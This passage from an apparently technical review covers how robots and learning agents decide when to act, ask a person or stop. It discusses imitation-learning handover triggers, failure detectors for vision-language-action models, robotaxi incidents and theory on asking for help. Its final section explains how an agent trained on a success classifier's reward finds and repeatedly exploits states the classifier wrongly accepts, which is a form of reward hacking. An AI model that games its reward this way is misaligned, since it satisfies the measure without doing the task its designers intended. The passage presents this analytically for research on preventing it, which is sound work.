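Ensemble-DAgger trains several policies and hands control to the expert when their chosen actions vary too much or their average action is too far from the expert's. The second check requires the expert to supply an action at every step. Lazy-DAgger avoids this with a classifier that predicts whether the policy and the expert would disagree by more than a set amount. It uses a second threshold for returning control, to keep control from switching back and forth. Both methods can treat a difference in style as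 an error, since two good drivers may take different lines through the same corner.

Biré and colleagues' RND-DAgger uses novelty instead. It trains a network on the situations in the training set to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and never change. The trained network becomes accurate on familiar situations but not on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a novelty score. In the experiments, the expert took over when this error exceeded twice its average on the training data, and kept control until the error had stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps.

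The comparison covered a car race, a maze and a simulated running robot, with computer programs as the experts.

| Method | Races finished | Handovers, race | Maze goals reached | Handovers, maze | Handovers, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 88% | – | 37% | – | – |
| DAgger | 94% | – | 45% | – | – |
| Lazy-DAgger | 94% | 3,437 | 58% | 1,238 | 312 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 95% | 2,785 | 63% | 2,871 | 1,452 |
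| RND-DAgger | 94% | 368 | 72% | 1,214 | 708 |

In the race, RND-DAgger needed 87% fewer handovers than Ensemble-DAgger and 89% fewer than Lazy-DAgger, with about the same success rate. On the running task, it needed more than twice as many handovers as Lazy-DAgger. All the methods, including behaviour cloning, performed about equally well on that task, so the extra help made little difference.

These figures count how often the expert took over, not how many actions the expert took. All three methods gathered a fixed number of expert actions in each round, so RND-DAgger reduced the number of interruptions but not the number of recorded examples. It also reduces the expert's work because it needs no expert input until it hands over control, whereas the tested versions of the other two methods compared the policy's action with the expert's at every step.

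Biré and colleagues also tried the race with a human expert. RND-DAgger did about as well as a method in which the person watches continuously and decides when to step in. It needed a similar number of demonstrations but less of the person's time. However, RND-DAgger requires the person to take control immediately, which is easy in a game but could be dangerous in a real car.

### How SAFE predicts failure

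A robot in use may have no expert standing by, so it needs a way to detect trouble by itself. Recent work on this concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *SAFE* that these models succeed on up to 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30–60% of attempts at new ones. A detector that treated every unfamiliar task as a failure would therefore stop many runs that would have succeeded. Their detector, also called SAFE, instead estimates whether the current run will fail.

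1. At each step, SAFE reads the VLA's hidden state, the list of numbers that its final layer computes before producing a movement.
2. A small network converts this list into a number between 0 and 1, and SAFE adds up these numbers over the run to get a failure score s_t. (Another version uses a network with memory and doesn't add them up.)
3. Training uses recorded successes and failures from several tasks. It pushes scores up in failed runs and down in successful ones.
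4. SAFE raises an alarm at step t if s_t > μ_t + h_t. Here μ_t is the average score at that step in held-out successful runs, and h_t is a margin.

The threshold has to change over time because the score accumulates. A total of 5 might be alarming after 10 steps but ordinary after 100. The margin comes from a version of conformal prediction that treats each run's scores as a single curve. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the probability that it ever triggers an alarm is at most a chosen rate α.

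This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even the limit on false alarms may not hold for a run on a new task, because that run is not exchangeable with runs on familiar tasks.

### Results on unseen tasks

Gu and colleagues tested several scores on four combinations of VLA and simulator. The table gives the average AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Score | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
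|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| LogpZO, a learned novelty score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |

SAFE's performance dropped the least on unseen tasks. Most of its lead over nearest neighbours came from one of the four combinations, in which each robot had only one unseen task. Nearest neighbours did better on another. Gu and colleagues also gave failed runs to the other methods, so the comparison does not purely test novelty against expected failure. For example, the nearest-neighbour score is the distance to past successes minus the distance to past failures.

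Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, gave SAFE a harder test. They trained it on three tasks and tested it on seven, whereas Gu and colleagues had trained it on seven and tested it on three. Both groups used the same ten simulated tasks but recorded their own runs. The table gives AUROC on the unseen tasks for three VLAs.

| VLA | SAFE, seven training tasks | SAFE, three training tasks | LogpZO, three | FailureSpot, three |
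|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.733 | 0.677 | 0.673 | 0.818 |
| π0-FAST | 0.804 | 0.695 | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| OpenVLA | 0.735 | 0.545 | 0.548 | 0.503 |

With three training tasks, SAFE was barely better than chance on OpenVLA, and it beat LogpZO only on π0, by 0.004.

Ma and colleagues blame part of SAFE's difficulty on its labels. If a robot works normally for most of a run and then drops a pot, SAFE's training labels every step of the run as a failure. Their detector, FailureSpot, first learns from rough signs of trouble in the robot's movements, such as abrupt changes of plan. It then selects the training runs it is least certain about, and a person marks when the failure began in each.

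The rough signs alone are unreliable. On π0, a detector trained only on them had an AUROC of 0.304 on unseen tasks, so it usually ranked successful runs as more likely to fail than failed ones. One likely reason is that π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which involves no abrupt change of plan. The person's labels corrected this for π0, but FailureSpot still did no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones on OpenVLA.

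### Missed failures, false alarms and timing

AUROC doesn't show how many failures a detector would catch at a particular threshold. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) measured this for a detector that uses π0-FAST's uncertainty about each of the tokens it encodes movements in. A small network uses four measures of uncertainty for every token to predict whether the robot needs help. A person labelled each step by whether the robot's chosen action would advance the task.

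They trained the detector on runs with familiar arrangements of objects, then also tested it on 469 runs in which they had moved, turned or replaced objects. In the table, "caught" is the share of steps needing help that triggered an alarm. "False alarms" is the share of other steps that triggered one, estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Detector | Familiar: caught | Familiar: false alarms | Changed: caught | Changed: false alarms |
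|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled steps | 78% | 7% | 43% | 12% |
| Trained only on whether runs succeeded | 19% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 64% | 75% | 69% |

Changing the objects almost halved the share of steps needing help that the best detector caught. The conformal threshold was designed to miss at most 20% of these steps. It met that target on familiar arrangements, but only by also flagging about two-thirds of the steps on which the robot was doing fine.

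The detector trained on labelled steps looks more sensitive when judged on whole runs. When the objects were changed, it flagged 91% of the failing runs, but also about half of the successful ones.

In a separate analysis of timing, with runs of about 15 steps, this detector raised its first alarm in failing runs at step 5.6 on average. The detector trained only on outcomes raised its first alarm at step 7.9. It interrupted successful runs less often, with 0.1 alarms per run against 0.7. The alarm times are counted from the start of the run, so they don't show how much warning a person would get before the failure.

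Ma and colleagues compared the timing of alarms with the moment when a person judged that the failure had begun. At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's first alarm in a failing run came, on average, before that moment. Some of these early alarms may have correctly predicted the failure, but others may have been false alarms in runs that later failed for a different reason.

### Changed scenes and reworded instructions

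In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions, in simulation and on a real robot arm. Before using the robot, they also tried a remedy: they added distracting objects to familiar scenes, paraphrased the instructions and ran the VLA again. SAFECAST uses these extra runs to train the detector and set its threshold.

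The table gives F1 scores, averaged over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

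On both real robot policies, SAFE had a lower F1 score than a rule that flags every run. F1 favours that rule when most runs fail, as about 58% did with the real π0, and a robot that always stops is useless. But SAFE missed many failures. At α = 0.1, its F1 on the real π0 was only 0.17, which means it caught about one failure in ten, unless its alarms were right less often than random ones.

SAFECAST improved the average F1 in all four settings, but on the real π0 it still scored below the flag-everything rule at every threshold tested. The detector generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled altered runs of many kinds than when they used only those with distracting objects and paraphrases. They acknowledge that performance may still drop when the robot meets a change unlike those in the altered runs.

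Karli and colleagues also found that more varied training runs could help. They tested their detector on different, simulated tasks, with a separately trained version of π0-FAST. When they added the runs with changed objects to the training data, the share of failing runs the detector caught rose from 39% to 72%.

### Unfamiliarity or expected failure?

During training, unfamiliarity is a good reason to call the expert, because the purpose is to collect examples where there are none. Even an unnecessary handover provides a new example. In the maze, RND-DAgger and Lazy-DAgger needed about the same number of handovers, but the policy trained with RND-DAgger's novelty trigger reached its goal more often.

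Once the robot is in use, expected failure is in principle a better reason to stop than novelty. As in the fetal ultrasound experiments, a system can handle an unfamiliar input well, so a robot that stopped for every new task would give up many successes. A failure detector could also catch a fumbled grasp on a familiar task, which a novelty detector could miss.

Current failure detectors achieve only part of this advantage. On unseen tasks, SAFE's AUROC was on average 0.04 higher than that of nearest neighbours, and with only three training tasks SAFE did worse than LogpZO on average. A failure detector also learns what failure looks like from examples, so its estimate on an unfamiliar input is an extrapolation. A low failure score is therefore less reliable when the input is very unfamiliar, which is a reason to use both signals. Saeed and colleagues tried something similar with language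 models, applying a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs, but it made little difference.

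## Acting, asking for help or stopping

When an input is unfamiliar, an AI can act on its best guess, ask a person, or fall back on a default such as stopping. The choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and on the downsides of each option.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a self-driving car sees an object on a quiet street and guesses that it is an empty bag. Driving over a bag costs nothing, but hitting something solid costs 100. Stopping costs 10. Asking a remote operator costs 2, mostly in delay. The operator corrects four-fifths of the car's wrong guesses and never overrules a right one. If q is the probability that the guess is wrong, the expected costs are:

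Driving on: 100q

Asking: 2 + 20q

Stopping: 10

Driving on has the lowest expected loss when q is below 2.5%, asking when q is between 2.5% and 40%, and stopping when q is above 40%. With no operator to ask, the car should drive on below 10% and stop above it, which is Chow's rule with abstention penalized one-tenth as much as an error.

These thresholds are only useful if the car can estimate q, and its estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. A designer who doesn't trust the estimates at all could compare the worst cases instead, which are 100 for driving on, 22 for asking and 10 for stopping. That comparison favours stopping, but it ignores the benefit of the new example the system gets from the answer when it asks.

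### When stopping is dangerous

On a fast road, the loss might be 50 for stopping and 30 + 20q for asking, because the car has to slow down in its lane while it waits. Driving on then has the lowest loss until q reaches 37.5%, and asking has the lowest loss above that, so stopping is never the best option.

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The police suspected a system failure, so this probably wasn't deliberate abstention, but the incident shows that stopping in traffic can be dangerous. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported no injuries but mentioned videos showing that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. According to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis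 Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), one passenger needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service. The staff told him to stay in the car, which he couldn't have left safely because of the traffic.

A better default makes the choice easier. If the car on the fast road can pull onto the hard shoulder with a loss of 15, it should do that whenever q is above 15%, and it can ask for help from there.

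Continuing to drive can also be a mistake. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, recalled its fleet in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic. California had banned its cars from freeways earlier that month after a series of incidents. In one, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

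### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that decides when to ask for help without anyone setting penalties. It keeps many models of the demonstrator, each assigning a probability to every action. The demonstrator may act partly at random, so one observed action rarely rules out a model, whereas it would in the noise-free version of KWIK learning. The imitator instead gives each model a weight, which it updates by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.

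At each step, the imitator considers only the leading models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.05, the first three qualify. The fourth doesn't, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1.

The probability that the imitator then takes a given action is the lowest that any leading model gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help. Suppose the imitator is driving a car behind a stationary lorry and has two leading models.

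| | Wait | Reverse | Overtake | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The car never overtakes on its own, because model B assigns overtaking a probability of zero. If model A is correct, the car still overtakes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), but only when the demonstrator chooses to. As long as the correct model is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be to take it.

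If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, the bound on queries is

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24 ÷ w + 12)

Here |A| is the number of actions and w is the weight that the imitator initially gives the correct model. The bound forces queries to become rarer but doesn't limit their total number. For example, if θ_t were 1 ÷ √t, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6 however long the task lasted. The imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never completely stop asking.

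The bound can be extremely loose. In a simulation, Cohen and colleagues had the imitator choose restaurant features for a travel agency's clients, using about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could ask at every step without exceeding it.

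The guarantee requires the correct model to be on the imitator's list (realizability) and α to be well chosen. The correct model stays among the leading ones throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α should be much smaller than w. But dividing α by ten multiplies the bound on queries by a thousand. Nobody knows w in advance, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the task to restart. Earlier theory assumed that a learner could start again after a failure, for example with a new car after a crash. The theorem shows that if the demonstrator would almost never cause a particular disaster, the imitator is unlikely to cause it either, provided the world reacts to both in the same way. But the upper bound on the imitator's risk falls much more slowly than the demonstrator's own risk.

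### Why small risks add up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must avoid any irreparable error. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who reveals the action they would take. To survive the whole run, the agent has to survive every round, so the chances multiply. With a 0.999 chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is

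0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A learner whose average risk per round falls to zero can still be unsafe. If the risk is 1/T in each of T rounds, the average approaches zero as T grows, but the chance of surviving all T rounds stays at about 37%. A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds requires a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per round.

The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar one. Formally, using the action from input x′ on input x changes the chance of surviving the round by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

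Even then, they prove that in general an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to meet catastrophe eventually. In their proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from the mentor's answer in one. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

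Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 of them the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

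### Which mentors an agent can learn from

The agent can escape this result if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds spent asking then shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. The class must meet one of two conditions:

- It has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.
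- It has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the learner sees the correct answer after every round. The inputs can then be anything.

Rules that answer "yes" above some unknown number between 0 and 1 have a VC dimension of 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always pick another number from the remaining gap and make the learner's guess wrong. The theorem therefore covers these rules only if the inputs are smooth.

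The algorithm asks the mentor for help in a small, random share of rounds and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the mentor, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has never chosen on a sufficiently similar input. For example, if the mentor always waited in similar situations, a car about to overtake will ask first, even if the scene is familiar. Any mistake that gets through this check is on an input close to one where the mentor took the same action, so local generalization limits the risk.

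This result compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can meet the guarantee and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that job.

### When actions change what happens next

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that pursue rewards in a world their actions can permanently change. In the first paper, the agent and the mentor were judged on the same sequence of inputs. Here, the agent's actions affect which situations it faces, so one mistake can leave it somewhere the mentor would never have gone.

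Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two doors. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying can't find out which is which without risking getting stuck behind the wrong one. Under some earlier definitions of success, an agent that chose the wrong door could still count as successful, because it does as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that chose the wrong door falls further behind in every later round.

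They prove that both this shortfall and the number of queries grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Their argument builds on the earlier result. An irreversible mistake can add at most about T to the shortfall in a run of T rounds, so if the total risk of such mistakes shrinks towards zero, the expected loss is a shrinking fraction of T. The agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never uses its rewards, so the guarantee covers matching the mentor, not doing better.

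Over T rounds, the number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, in a million rounds the agent would ask about 3% of the time with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. The authors call this "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of queries.

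The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Current detectors are far from that. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used five scores based on unfamiliarity to predict when the robot policy OpenVLA would fail. On tasks absent from the detectors' training data, four of the scores had a balanced accuracy between 0.49 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.64. This tests failure prediction rather than novelty detection, but a robot that used any one of the four weaker scores to decide when to ask for help would do little better than asking at random.

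### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how good the expert is. In learning to defer, the system trains on past cases that include the expert's answers, so it can estimate whether it or the expert is more likely to be right about a new case. It hands the case to the expert if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose a system is right about one kind of medical scan 80% of the time and the radiologist is right 75% of the time. The system should read those scans itself, even though it is often wrong. On another kind, the system is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 99.5%. Handing those over is worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than 4.5% of the harm from an error. A rule that asks whenever confidence is below 90% would wrongly hand over the first kind, and would wrongly keep the second whenever the burden of asking is that small.

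*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) applies similar reasoning to deciding when to intervene in a language-model agent's run. Triggers based on uncertainty also fire on runs that would have succeeded, and the signal that best detects a failing run isn't the best one for finding the step where intervening would help. Its method, VoS, estimates how much an intervention would help at each step and separately limits how often it disturbs successful runs.

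Both approaches learn from past cases. A deferral rule may have learned that radiologists read chest scans well, but it has little basis for predicting how well they would read a kind of scan that neither they nor the system has seen.

### Robots that ask which plan to follow

Sometimes the situation is familiar but the instruction is unclear. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system called KnowNo, gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

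1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. A conformal threshold, set on about 400 held-out scenarios, removes the options with low probabilities.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set, so the robot asks for help. For tasks with several steps, the method scores each held-out scenario by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

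Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order from most to least likely until their probabilities reach a chosen total.

| Method | Sorting: success | Sorting: steps with a question | Kitchen: success | Kitchen: tasks with a question |
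|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot needed help at least once in 92% of trials. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, which met the target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can execute any plan it chooses, that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and that the person always answers correctly.

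### Asking a question or asking for a demonstration

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system, UPS, samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy and uses a learned simulator to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words and gives each distinct result a probability, along with "none of the above". A conformal threshold then removes the unlikely options, and UPS responds to what is left:

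- If one movement is left, the robot carries it out.
- If several options are left, it asks the person a question.
- If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take control and show it what to do. It then trains on the corrections.

The model can be overconfident when the sampled movements are all alike. Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sampled movements put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favours the right-hand hole and doesn't account for the possibility that the user is left-handed. UPS therefore has the model list the possible intentions first and then judge how well each result fits each one, which moves some of the probability to "none of the above".

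The table shows the average share of steps on which a person had to help, with each question counted as one step. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to step in.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | Ensemble-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Put a block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

UPS needed the least help on all three tasks, though only slightly less than HG-DAgger on the block task. On ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a version that never asked. Training on the corrections added another 15 points on both real-robot tasks. Each type of instruction had only 20 trials, so 15 points is a difference of three trials.

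The guarantee still holds only if new tasks resemble the 80 used to set the threshold, and Yuan and colleagues also assume that the descriptions match what the movements would do. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a movement will succeed, the system could carry it out with high confidence when it should have asked for a demonstration.

### When the helper is busy or wrong

These methods mostly assume the helper answers at once and is right, or at least as accurate as the system needs to be. But answers can be delayed when many systems ask for help together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating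 the real world* (2025), so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In a natural disaster, hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency vehicles. Stanford CIS noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if remote operators handle each car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

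The theorems on asking limit how often one agent asks over a long run, but not how many agents ask at once. An event unfamiliar to one car in a fleet is probably unfamiliar to all of them. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 operators can keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to ten questions per car an hour, the company needs about 167. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they needed less help to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

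An available helper can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an example. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote operator in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was still picking up children. There was no crash, but it would have been better for the car to stay stopped.

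In the cost example at the start, the operator never overrules a right guess. If the operator instead gets 5% of all questions wrong, asking costs 2 + 5 = 7 whatever the value of q, so the car should drive on when q is below 7% and ask when it is above. If the operator gets more than 8% wrong, asking costs more than stopping, and the car should never ask. A second operator could check the answers, but two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

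## Examples of success as a target for optimization

An imitator ends up in unfamiliar situations by accident, but an agent that optimizes for a goal learned from examples can reach them through its own search. This can happen because the inputs that its goal classifier misjudges may be the easiest way to get a high score.

### From pictures to a reward

A household robot could learn to lay a table by reinforcement learning after its owner shows it photographs of laid tables. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more of a numerical reward, so the robot's designers have to turn the photographs into a reward.

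They usually do this with a success classifier. They train it on states of the world, such as camera images, in which the task is finished (positives) or unfinished (negatives). The classifier outputs a probability that state s is a success, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

r(s) = log p(success | s)

A state with a probability of 0.99 earns −0.01, one with 0.5 earns −0.69 and one with 0.01 earns −4.6. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note that these values often rise smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, so it gets useful feedback before it first succeeds.

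The owner may need to supply only a few photographs. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) trains a model on many earlier tasks, each with examples of success and failure, so that it can infer a classifier for a new task from only a few examples of success.

### Why the agent finds the classifier's mistakes

Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000 unfinished tables. A robot that passes through 50,000 unfinished states in training will encounter about five that the classifier accepts, and each will bring the same reward as a properly laid table. If one of them is easier to reach than a laid table, training will make the robot return to it. The classifier's error rate is still one in 10,000 on randomly chosen unfinished tables, but it may be close to 100% on the tables the robot now produces.

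Testing the classifier on held-out photographs would not reveal this. The robot's training depends on the classifier's scores, so the states it reaches are not exchangeable with those in the photographs. The result resembles an attack in which someone finds one misclassified input and submits it repeatedly, except that nobody intends it.

Singh and colleagues argue that fixed negatives can prevent this only if they cover the whole range of possible states. They instead ask the user about some of the states the robot reaches. At regular intervals, the robot shows the user one of the states it has reached since the last question, the one the classifier rated most likely to be a success. The user says whether it is a success, and the classifier trains on the answer.

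Singh and colleagues found that requesting labels for the cases where the classifier is least certain, as many learning systems do, didn't work very well. A robot in training heads for states with high scores, so the harmful mistakes are those where the classifier confidently accepts an unfinished state. With 25 to 75 label requests per training run, their robot learned to put books on a shelf, drape cloth over an object and push a mug onto a coaster. Each task took one to four hours of practice.

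### The agent's own states as negatives

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) had earlier proposed a remedy that doesn't require asking questions. Its method, VICE, starts with only success examples and gets its negative examples from the agent.

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Train the classifier to tell the success examples from those states.
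3. Train the policy to earn more of the new reward, then return to step 1.

This labels the agent's real successes as negatives too, which looks like a mistake. But suppose a state makes up a share e of the success examples and a share a of the agent's states. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best possible classifier outputs

e ÷ (e + a)

If a properly laid table makes up 2% of both the success examples and the states the agent visits, the classifier gives it a score of 0.5, so real successes like this one keep some reward. A fake that never appears among the examples scores 0 once the agent has visited it and the classifier has been retrained.

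This works only if the classifier can distinguish a fake from a real one. If the fake sandwich from the earlier example gives the same camera and scale readings as a real sandwich, the classifier has to give both the same score, and extra negative examples lower that score for both.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with both a fixed classifier, trained with negative examples from an agent acting at random, and the true reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version that rewards success at every step.

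| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged robot to a point | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push an object with a robot arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal and made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. In a second version, which rewards reaching the goal at least once, it finished 3.93 metres away on average, further than it started. VICE beat even the true reward on two tasks, probably because the true reward gives no guidance until the agent first reaches the goal.

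These distances don't show why the fixed classifier failed. The agent may have found states that the classifier wrongly accepted, or the classifier may have given every state near the start the same low score, which would leave the agent with no signal about which way to move.

*SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, offers VICE as one of two ways to train a success classifier. The other is to collect the negatives by hand, which researchers still do. *PAKT* (2026) recorded about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives for each task, then froze the classifier before the robot's training began. The negatives deliberately included near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. Training on near misses makes false acceptances rarer, but only for failures similar to those recorded.

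### Recursive classification

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) drops the separate reward. Its method, recursive classification of examples, trains one classifier C(s, a) to predict whether action a in state s will lead to success later. The odds C ÷ (1 − C) are meant to equal the probability of future success, with later successes counting for less.

Training gives the success examples a label of 1. Every other recorded state gets the label

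γw ÷ (1 + γw)

where w is the classifier's own odds for the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later success. If w is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the label is 0.33, which corresponds to odds of 0.495. Training therefore passes the odds of success back from each step to the one before, and the policy chooses actions for which C is high.

With 200 success examples per task, the method learned to pick an object out of a bin and to hammer in a nail, while none of the older methods made any progress on either. It also learned to reach for objects whose sizes differed from those in the examples.

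Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that success examples cannot determine how likely each state is to be a success. Suppose a person shows a robot 100 pictures of tidied objects, 80 on a high shelf and 20 on a low one. The person may have used both shelves equally often, with the high shelf four times as likely to count as tidy, but the pictures would be the same if the person used the high shelf four times as often and both shelves were equally likely to count as tidy.

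Any method must therefore assume how often the person visited each state. Methods usually assume that the person visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's recorded experience. A robot that mostly works near the floor would then wrongly conclude that high shelves are better. Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a worst-case version, in which the ideal policy matches the mix of examples, if the robot can, by putting 80% of objects on the high shelf and 20% on the low one.

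Even without a separate reward, the policy still seeks high scores, because it maximizes a classifier's output. The method's convergence proof covers only classifiers that store a separate value for every state and so never have to extrapolate to unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated even when the policy works well, so a designer could not safely use them to decide when the robot should abstain.

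### MURAL and the attraction of novelty

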